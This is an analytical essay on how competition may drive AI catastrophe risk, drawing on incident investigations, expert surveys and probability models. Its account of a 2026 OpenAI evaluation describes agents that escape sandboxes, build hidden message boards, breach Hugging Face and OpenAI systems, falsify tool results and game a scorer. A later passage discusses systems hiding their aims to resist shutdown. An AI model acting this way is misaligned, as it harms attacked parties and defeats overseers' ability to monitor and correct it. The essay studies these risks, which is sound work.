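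Later research has tried to measure safety separately from capability. MASK, a 2025 benchmark for deception also led by Ren, first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure, so broader knowledge alone does not raise a model's score. Chen and colleagues compare the same model before and after training, which removes differences between larger and smaller models. Their capability check rejects methods that reduce a model's general capability but not methods that increase it, so it cannot completely rule out safetywashing. However, large capability gains seem unlikely with only 30 minutes of training on one chip.

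### Findings that nobody acts on

Research cannot prevent a dangerous release if the developer ignores the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. According to *Media Monitor*, *The New York Times* reported that months before the attack, employees had also warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training.

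In this case somebody had noticed the problem, and the failure came afterwards. More researchers might have produced only more warnings, though more evidence can make a warning harder to dismiss. OpenAI did act on its tests when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company acts on half of the serious flaws its researchers find, more research prevents half as many dangerous releases as it would if the company acted on all of them. Changing how the company responds could then do as much good as hiring more researchers.

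### Why a low share does not settle the matter

Some people doubt that more research would help because the problem is too hard, and others because developers will solve it anyway. A simple calculation shows that both could be right about different flaws. If each team of researchers has a probability p of finding a certain flaw, and the teams work independently, the probability that at least one of n teams finds it is:

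1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one team finds the flaw | With ten teams | With 20 teams | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 65.1% | 87.8% | 22.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the number of teams helps most with flaws that are moderately hard to find. Ten teams will almost certainly find the easiest flaw on their own, and adding teams that use current methods won't help find a flaw those methods can't detect.

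If 500 teams work on AI, ten teams make up 2 per cent of the field in every row of the table. The low share is therefore compatible with a serious shortage of safety research, with no shortage, and with a problem that needs new methods more than extra people. Even a gain of one percentage point could justify ten more teams if the flaw might cause an existential catastrophe.

Assuming that teams work independently may overstate the value of extra effort, because researchers who read the same papers tend to try the same things. Chen and colleagues found this among their automated researchers. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95 per cent did. The scores still improved, but a lack of variety is probably a bigger handicap when searching for unknown flaws, where no score shows that an approach has missed something.

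Developers could get better evidence of how many flaws they have missed by having two teams examine the same system separately. If each team finds 20 flaws and ten of them are the same, there are probably about 40 in total (20 × 20 ÷ 10), of which the teams have found 30. If only two are the same, there are probably about 200, and the teams have missed about 160. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total when both teams find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

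## Incident investigations and the last links of the chain

An accident can reveal a flaw that nobody found beforehand. Investigators trace the flaw back to the decisions that allowed it, and then to the conditions under which people made those decisions. This is the main way safety specialists have connected disasters to social conditions such as competition. AI incidents in 2026 gave them new cases to study, but people regained control each time. The incidents therefore provide some evidence on link 3 of the example chain (from a dangerous release to loss of control) but very little on link 4 (from loss of control to irreversible catastrophe).

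### From the equipment up to the government

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen set out an influential version of this method in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He divided a dangerous activity into levels, with the physical process, such as a ship at sea or a chemical plant, at the bottom. The staff who run it are on the next level up, followed by their managers, the company, the regulators and industry associations, and finally the government. Laws, budgets and instructions pass down through the levels, and reports of what is happening pass up. The investigator places the accident at the bottom of a diagram and works upward, asking which decisions at each level created the conditions on the level below.

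One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the loading and the timetable. Each could see only their own part of the problem, and together their decisions left little room for a mistake.

Rasmussen also explained why safety margins tend to shrink. Managers try to cut costs and workers try to save effort, and both push an activity towards the limit of what is safe. If there are several layers of protection, removing one usually has no visible effect, so nobody learns how close the limit is. He argued that fierce competition makes this worse by focusing managers on short-term financial survival. His account supports links 1 and 2, but it suggests that precautions erode gradually, without anybody deciding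 to accept a dangerous system.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to describing an accident as a chain of failures. Someone has to choose where the chain starts, and that choice affects who gets the blame. An accident can also happen when every component works as designed. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she argued that accidents result from inadequate control across a whole system. Under her approach, an investigator asks what each controller, such as a pilot, a manager or a regulator, was supposed to prevent, what they believed was happening, what information was available, and whether they could have acted on it.

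In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI. They argue that good test results for a model cannot establish that the model, its users and the organisation around it are safe together. They also reject the debate about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, because they think it distracts from how harm arises in real systems. This is mainly a disagreement about priorities, since Leveson's approach does not limit how large a failure of control could be.

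Her objection applies to the example chain, which is a linear sequence of failures. A causal graph with joint causes and feedback addresses part of the objection. But an investigator who looked only for the chain's five stages could still miss an interaction that mattered more than any of those stages.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, are unusually well documented at almost all of Rasmussen's levels. In both, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS could act on a reading from one sensor, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

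In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul aircraft with more efficient engines. In early 2011, Boeing's chief executive was still talking about designing a completely new aircraft. That July, American Airlines ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet formally launched. Boeing launched it as the 737 MAX the following month. This sequence is good evidence that Airbus influenced Boeing's decision to update the 737.

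Later documents link commercial pressure to safety decisions. A US House of Representatives committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and published its findings in September 2020. Boeing had agreed to discount Southwest Airlines' aircraft by $1 million each if the MAX required simulator training for its pilots. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function could increase certification and training demands. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

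According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the MAX differed in important ways. In Leveson's terms, the regulator was controlling an aircraft it did not fully understand, partly because of what Boeing chose to tell it.

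The evidence is strongest for the claim that Boeing played down MCAS to avoid extra training. Minimal training was a selling point against Airbus, and an airline that could have bought Airbus aircraft was well placed to demand a discount. The link between competition from Airbus and MCAS's reliance on one sensor depends more on inference. Boeing's engineers had also misjudged how quickly pilots would react to a fault, and a company without rivals could have made the same mistake.

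The official Indonesian investigation listed nine contributing factors, which covered design, certification, maintenance and the crew but not rivalry with Airbus. Most of the evidence about commercial pressure came from investigators who could obtain Boeing's internal records.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave participants an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. Those participants judged the outcome they had been told more probable than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

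An accident investigator already knows the outcome when reading the evidence. The 2013 minutes look ominous now, but companies often discuss how to avoid extra training, and usually no crash follows. To judge how strong a warning the minutes were, an investigator would also need to read similar minutes from projects that turned out well.

Claims about causes, such as those based on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of disasters, also need a comparison with projects that did not have accidents. Suppose 90 per cent (an invented figure) of large engineering projects are under strong competitive pressure. Even if this pressure had no effect on safety, investigators would find it in about 90 per cent of the projects that had accidents.

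Airbus, Boeing's rival in the same market, also put new engines on an old design, but no similar crashes followed. Competition alone was therefore not enough to cause this kind of accident. However, Airbus was ahead and had more room under the wing for larger engines, so it would probably have lost less by being cautious. The comparison is consistent with pressure harming safety at a company that is behind, but one pair of companies is not enough to establish this.

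### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Each AI agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But many sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet for limited purposes.

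In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble back to May:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the shared service during training to leave each other notes and reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
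| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let evaluations resume |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
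| 19–20 July | Remained active inside OpenAI's systems | OpenAI investigated a new alert, connected the activity to Hugging Face and began shutting it down |

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

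Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers within hours, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

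OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several causes in training. One agent, for example, broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI believes the unauthorised message boards grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

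OpenAI had some safeguards that did not cover these evaluations. It already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the agents in ExploitGym. It also ran the evaluations without the instructions and checks it uses in products. In later tests, using the instructions and software from ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure less common, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

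The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July also did not know about the message board or did not understand its importance, although another team had seen agents using one in May. They removed the weaknesses they knew about, but not the conditions that had led agents to look for weaknesses. Leveson's questions apply well to this failure because the people in charge had an incomplete picture of the system.

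### Where the investigations stopped

OpenAI's summary covers the technology, the staff and the organisation, which are the bottom and middle levels of Rasmussen's diagram. It says that monitoring did not cover the evaluations and that early warnings did not lead to an adequate response. It does not examine whether competition contributed to either failure. OpenAI describes its longer report as an account of technical lessons and says it is reviewing its response processes separately.

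Wijk and colleagues could not have answered the question either. They and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about the agents and their behaviour. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that they had mentioned every redaction important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the large amount of text.

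The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more thorough inquiry, which METR thinks could take weeks or months. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. Even this inquiry would examine the role of competition only if investigators also asked why the developer had trained and supervised its models that way. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

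The absence of competition from these reports is therefore weak evidence that it played no part. The Indonesian report on the 737 MAX did not list rivalry with Airbus either. For OpenAI, the most useful records would be those about the decisions not to monitor the evaluations and to resume them on 7 July. A rejected request for computing power would suggest that cost mattered. A message about a rival's launch would point to competition. If the records contained only discussions of whether the repairs were adequate, a simple misjudgement would be more likely.

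Neglect is better supported, because OpenAI had effective safeguards that it did not use. It also failed to act on early warnings, though hindsight may make those look clearer than they were. To judge the decision of 27 June, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Hindsight may also make the proposed remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors for the investigation so that they were better at recognising exactly this type of behaviour. The system available in July might have done worse, and the current one might miss a different kind of attack.

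The incident also differs from the example chain in that OpenAI had not released the model responsible for most of the attack. The danger arose during safety testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. Running more tests could have made an escape more likely unless OpenAI had also improved isolation and monitoring.

### What the incidents show about link 3

The breach shows that AI agents can leave an isolated environment and attack another company without anyone telling them to, and that the developer may not notice for days. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were, had already cut them off.

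The people responsible for the agents could still stop them once they understood what was happening, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. In late June, they had found one of the runs and let it continue. The main failures were in noticing and interpreting the agents' behaviour. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it showed that loss of control had become possible.

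The agents' access to OpenAI's own infrastructure was more worrying, because people rely on such infrastructure to monitor and stop AI systems. Even so, OpenAI began removing the agents' accounts and programs within hours of recognising the problem. Shutting down the whole family of research models took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had finished, but found another version six days later.

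OpenAI's September incident and the intrusions by Claude models during misconfigured tests followed the same general pattern. OpenAI ended its September run within hours, which suggests it had become faster at stopping its agents. However, a single agent that reached a public chatbot was a much easier problem than hundreds of agents attacking another company.

We cannot estimate the probability of link 3 from these incidents. Developers have disclosed only some of the cases they noticed, and nobody knows how many they missed. The number of independent attempts is also unclear, because the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the July evaluations shared the same weaknesses and influenced each other.

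### Whether a loss of control would be permanent

With no cases of link 4 to investigate, researchers have asked what an AI system would need to do to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and what could stop it.

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find one. They examined only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

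The team studied nuclear war, pandemics and climate change:

- **Nuclear war** would probably leave survivors, even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Pandemics** could plausibly cause extinction, but an AI system would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.
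- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce them in enormous quantities without governments stopping it.

The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: extinction as an objective, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and conceal its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, but says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

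These findings suggest that link 4 is difficult when the outcome is extinction, but they are less relevant to other existential catastrophes. A permanent loss of human control would not require killing isolated communities, and most people might remain alive and comfortable in the process that Kulveit and co-authors describe.

The first requirement is also open to dispute. A system might cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing something else, much as people have wiped out species they had no wish to harm. Vermeer would presumably answer that killing the last survivors takes deliberate effort. That answer is reasonable for pandemics but weaker for a change that makes the whole planet uninhabitable, because the system would not need to find the survivors separately.

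Sienicki and Sienicki take a broader approach. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, they argue that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery each need their own evidence or argument. Applied to the Hugging Face breach, their division shows how far the incident was from an existential catastrophe:

| Step | What happened in July 2026 | What an existential catastrophe would require |
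|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Agents escaped from their sandboxes | A failure with potentially global consequences |
| Spread | They entered systems at OpenAI, Hugging Face and a few other services | Harm to humanity's survival, civilisation or control over its future |
| Intervention | Hugging Face cut them off, and OpenAI later shut them down | Every effective attempt to stop the harm fails or comes too late |
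| Recovery | The companies replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt damaged systems | Nobody survives, or the survivors have no realistic way back |

Link 4 is hard to assess as a single claim partly because it combines the last three steps. Dividing it into those steps shows where evidence from other fields could help. Studies of power cuts and financial crises are relevant to how failures spread, and studies of past disasters are relevant to recovery, although none of these disasters involved an opponent trying to prevent recovery.

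The steps may also fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm has a 10 per cent chance of spreading worldwide, intervention then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and recovery after that also has a 10 per cent chance of failing. The probability of all three is one in 1,000. But if the worldwide harm also disabled the communications needed for intervention and recovery, their chances of failing might each rise to 50 per cent, and the probability of all three would be one in 40. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point without numbers, saying that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure.

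### A system that prevents correction

The strongest objection to taking reassurance from past incidents is that they involved only systems people were able to stop. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that people would shut it down if they noticed what it was doing, and so have a reason to hide its intentions until it could prevent a shutdown. If so, people would contain each incident until they faced a system that could resist them, and their earlier successes would be weak evidence that they could stop it.

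The Hugging Face breach gives this reply some support. The agents went to great lengths to deceive the automated scorer, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, they had falsified tool results, apparently as small tests. But OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and the agents' written reasoning often openly described what they were doing. People therefore contained agents that were making little effort to escape human correction, which is only weak evidence that people could contain a system that was trying to escape it.

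The reply also depends on assumptions that need support. The system would need an aim that shutdown would frustrate, enough understanding of its situation to hide that aim, and the ability to defeat people who had other AI systems to help them. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that control over resources could help a system achieve many objectives, but they deny that every capable system must seek power or resist intervention. In July, some agents refused to join the attack, so even copies of the same model did not all behave alike.

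Much of the disagreement is about whether there would be a warning. If AI systems improve gradually, some should try to resist correction before they are good enough to succeed, and developers could learn from those failures. Wijk and colleagues use similar reasoning about falsified transcripts. They doubt that they missed a completely successful falsification, because they would have expected to see intermediate attempts as well. However, a system that understood its own weakness might make no early attempt. Developers who saw no attempts would then need evidence about the system's aims, as well as its behaviour, to tell whether it was safe or waiting until it could succeed.

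## Expert judgement and numerical risk models

No experiment or incident has tested the last links of the example chain, so every estimate of the whole risk depends on judgement. Researchers can ask many experts to rate the overall risk, or they can divide the route to catastrophe into steps and assign a number to each. Both methods produce figures that look like measurements, but experts and modellers often rely on the same scenarios and the same few studies.

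### A survey of 272 experts

The Delphi method is a survey in several anonymous rounds. Between rounds, participants see how the others answered and why, and may then change their answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to well-known colleagues.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers recruited them through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, an open form and professional networks. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. Of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked, 163 completed the survey. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

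The survey covered 24 risks, and participants rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like privacy or democracy. Participants did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

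Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, each at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual, and a 7 per cent chance with practical measures. Saeri and colleagues report a range of 14 to 17 per cent for competitive dynamics and governance failure under business as usual, so the figure for governance failure (rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI) is about 14 per cent.

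The difference between the two futures suggests that the experts consider racing easier to reduce than some other dangers. Practical measures cut the estimate for competitive dynamics by 58 per cent, but the estimate for dangerous capabilities by only 44 per cent, from 21.5 to 12. Saeri and colleagues' point that higher estimates have more room to fall does not explain this gap, because the estimate for dangerous capabilities started higher. One participant argued that developers could reduce racing by forming a jointly owned insurance company through which they policed one another. However, the survey did not say which measures to assume, so participants may have imagined very different ones.

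The study's main results are averages of the final answers, so they do not show how far opinions moved between rounds. Other researchers could calculate this from the public data. The written comments show that some experts changed their minds. One wrote that they had changed their scores after reading the other experts' comments, because many severe scenarios could be traced back to a competitive race. Others wrote that they were keeping their earlier ratings.

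### What a rating adds

The 16.6 per cent is not an estimate of existential risk, because it includes much smaller losses. One participant complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well overall. A 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced much lower estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put the chance at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

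The rating also does not measure how much difference competition makes. That would require a second estimate for a world with very little competition, which the survey did not include. The estimate for the future with practical measures is a poor substitute, because such measures might make systems safer without reducing competition.

The survey's description of competitive dynamics also assumes part of the example chain. It defines the risk as competition to develop and deploy AI rapidly, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". A participant who doubted link 1, from competition to too little safety work, could have given a low rating, but the question was not about whether the link exists. The risk categories also overlap. If a race led to the release of a system that pursued the wrong goals and caused a catastrophe, that catastrophe could count under competitive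 dynamics, dangerous capabilities or misalignment, so adding up the ratings would count it several times.

A large panel is less informative than it looks if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose that each expert's error has a correlation of ρ (rho) with every other expert's. The number of independent experts who would be equally informative is:

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Sixty-eight participants said they had expertise in competitive dynamics. If the correlation between their errors, ρ, were 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration), their combined estimate would be only as informative as that of about 3.2 independent experts, and quadrupling the panel to 272 would raise that number only to about 3.3. The study's margin of error, from 12.0 to 21.6 per cent, reflects disagreement among the experts, so a mistake they all shared would not widen it.

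Experts who have read the same accounts of AI races probably share some mistakes, and the Delphi method may make this worse by showing them each other's reasons. If one participant describes a convincing scenario and ten others raise their ratings, the new average reflects one argument rather than eleven pieces of evidence. The exchange can still be useful if it corrects a misunderstanding or points out something participants had overlooked.

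Expert ratings are most useful when the experts know things that have not been published. Employees of frontier developers might know whether a rival's launch ever led a company to shorten a test, but only nine participants said they worked for such a developer. Many comments on competition rely on public knowledge, such as comparisons with the car and chemical industries. The final round took place eight months before the breach of Hugging Face, so the ratings do not reflect what experts may have learned from it. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

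### Questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to make long-range forecasts more useful by finding earlier events that would change them. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters in interviews which events in the coming decades might make them much more or less worried. The interviews produced 75 questions. A conditional tree arranges such questions by date, with a branch for each answer and a revised forecast at the end of each branch.

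One way to measure how informative a question is uses the average change that its answer would make to the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance of a certain warning event, which would raise the forecast to 13 per cent, and an 80 per cent chance that it does not happen, which would lower the forecast to 3 per cent. The expected change is:

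0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points

The answer to a question about whether AI passes some new test might be equally likely to move the forecast to 5.5 or 4.5 per cent. The expected size of the change would be only half a percentage point, even if the question attracted far more interest.

The Institute asked eight superforecasters how different answers to each question would change their forecasts of extinction. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Informative questions tended to be about serious warning events, such as AI systems seeking power or causing many deaths without an effective response, more than about steady progress in AI capabilities. However, the group was small, and people may not know in advance how an event would change their minds.

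A related study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together people worried about AI and sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. The most useful question due to be settled by 2030 was whether an independent evaluator would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Most of the disagreement concerned what would happen later, or how the world works in general.

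An event in a conditional tree can be informative about catastrophe without being a cause of it. For example, a failed agreement between developers might raise the forecast probability of catastrophe only because it reveals how poor their relations are. Conditional trees can therefore identify events worth monitoring, but preventing those events would not always reduce the risk.

For link 1, a tree could include the question of whether OpenAI will announce by a certain date that it has relaxed a safeguard because a rival released a dangerous system. OpenAI's own rules require it to announce any such change. People who disagree about link 1 should give different answers, and the outcome would be some evidence about who was right.

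### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk by dividing one route to catastrophe into six premises. The route involves AI systems that can make and carry out plans and that understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The last column below describes how competition might affect each premise and is not part of his estimate.

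| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Possible effect of competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Faster progress |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | More to lose by falling behind |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | Less time to solve the technical problem |
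| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as over $1 trillion | 65% | Less testing and earlier deployment |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Less cooperation in response, but also rival systems that might help to contain the damage |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No obvious effect |

Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability that every premise is true:

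0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith's result, about 5 per cent, became one of the best-known estimates of existential risk from AI. He raised it to more than 10 per cent in 2022, and AI has changed greatly since then, so the original figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Carlsmith discussed competition but did not make it a separate premise, so his total is for a world with the level of competition he expected. Because he multiplied the probabilities of the stages rather than risk differences, his 5 per cent is the total probability of one route and does not show how much any factor contributes to it.

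To estimate competition's contribution, someone would have to choose a second set of probabilities for a world with less competition. If the fourth premise had a probability of 50 per cent in that world instead of 65, because developers tested their systems for longer, the overall probability would fall to about 4 per cent. Competition would then account for about 1.2 percentage points of the original estimate.

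That result depends on the choice of 50 per cent. With 60 per cent, competition would contribute 0.4 points, and with 30 per cent it would contribute 2.8. Carlsmith's argument provides no reason to prefer any of these figures, and changing the other premises as well would widen the range. The calculation shows what a belief about competition implies and provides no evidence that the belief is true.

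### The dispute over multiplying stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each stage, and so about a 2 per cent chance overall, but Trump won the nomination. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same objection when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

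The objection identifies three possible mistakes:

- **Ignoring what earlier stages reveal.** A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be higher. Likewise, a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage is probably one in which people are bad at controlling it.
- **Leaving out other routes.** If one route has a 5 per cent probability and an independent route has the same, the probability of at least one is almost 10 per cent.
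- **Avoiding high numbers.** Suppose that each of six stages really has a 95 per cent probability. The total is 74 per cent. A cautious forecaster who writes 80 per cent for each stage gets 26 per cent, although none of the six answers looks far wrong.

Each of Carlsmith's premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, which in principle avoids the first mistake. But a person choosing a number may still not properly imagine a world where the earlier premises hold. The second mistake matters only if readers treat his estimate as the whole risk from AI. It covers power-seeking by AI systems before 2070 and leaves out routes such as the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and co-authors describe.

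The third mistake is harder to rule out, but splitting an estimate into several stages does not force the total to be low. Soares put the probability of Carlsmith's conclusion above 75 per cent, while other reviewers put it far below 1 per cent. The stages helped readers see where they disagreed but did not make their estimates converge.

Asking about a complete story has the opposite danger of producing too high an estimate, as Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on vivid scenarios showed. A forecaster can check for both mistakes by estimating the same risk in another way. One option is to list what would have to go right for humanity to avoid the catastrophe, give each item a probability and calculate the chance that all of them happen. If this method gives a 20 per cent chance of survival and the original one gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, at least one estimate is wrong. Silver's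 result is weaker evidence against his method than it may seem, because events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Researchers would need many forecasts of the same kind to judge the method.

### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have standard methods for combining the probabilities of several events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the large-scale use of two of them to a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors. A small example with invented numbers shows how these two methods work and what a third adds.

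Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw. Its developer tests the system, and an outside company reviews it. Each check has a 20 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If either check finds it, there is a 5 per cent chance that managers ignore the warning.

A **fault tree** starts from the event that the engineers want to prevent, here the release of the flawed system, and works backwards to its causes. The system is released if both checks miss the flaw or if managers ignore a warning. If the checks fail independently, both miss the flaw 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In the other 96 per cent of cases there is a warning, which managers ignore one time in 20, adding 4.8 percentage points. The probability of release is therefore 8.8 per cent.

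An **event tree** starts from an event and works forwards. After the release, monitoring might have a 90 per cent chance of detecting dangerous behaviour, and staff might then have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the system. The tree has three endings: staff stop the system (85.5 per cent), they notice the behaviour but fail to stop it (4.5 per cent), or nobody notices (10 per cent). The system therefore escapes control in 14.5 per cent of cases. Combining the two trees gives a probability of about 1.3 per cent that a system with such a flaw is released and escapes control.

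A **Bayesian network** represents conditions as points joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each point that depends on the points leading to it. Here, an arrow could run from competition to each of the two checks. Suppose that intense and mild competition are equally likely, and that both checks are worse when competition is intense:

| | Mild competition | Intense competition |
|---|---|---|
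| Each check misses the flaw | 10% | 30% |
| Both checks miss it | 1% | 9% |
| The developer releases the flawed system | 6.0% | 13.6% |

Each check still misses the flaw 20 per cent of the time on average, but because the same pressure weakens both, they now both miss it in 5 per cent of cases instead of 4. This raises the probability of release from 8.8 to about 9.8 per cent. The network also directly gives the effect of competition on release, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

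A Bayesian network can also update its estimates when new information arrives. If the developer's own tests missed the flaw, the probability of intense competition rises from 50 to 75 per cent. The probability that the outside review also missed it therefore rises from 20 to 25 per cent.

A model with these advantages needs more numbers. If a condition depends on ten others, each either present or absent, its table needs 1,024 probabilities. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten in a model with five quantities to 45 in a model with ten. Most current AI risk models assume that the quantities are independent, which is rarely justified. Because an ordinary Bayesian network is acyclic, it can represent a feedback loop only if the modeller divides the loop into time steps.

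The example network could include competition only because someone supplied the figures of 10 and 30 per cent. Those figures would also have to be free of confounding, for example by the pace of technical progress.

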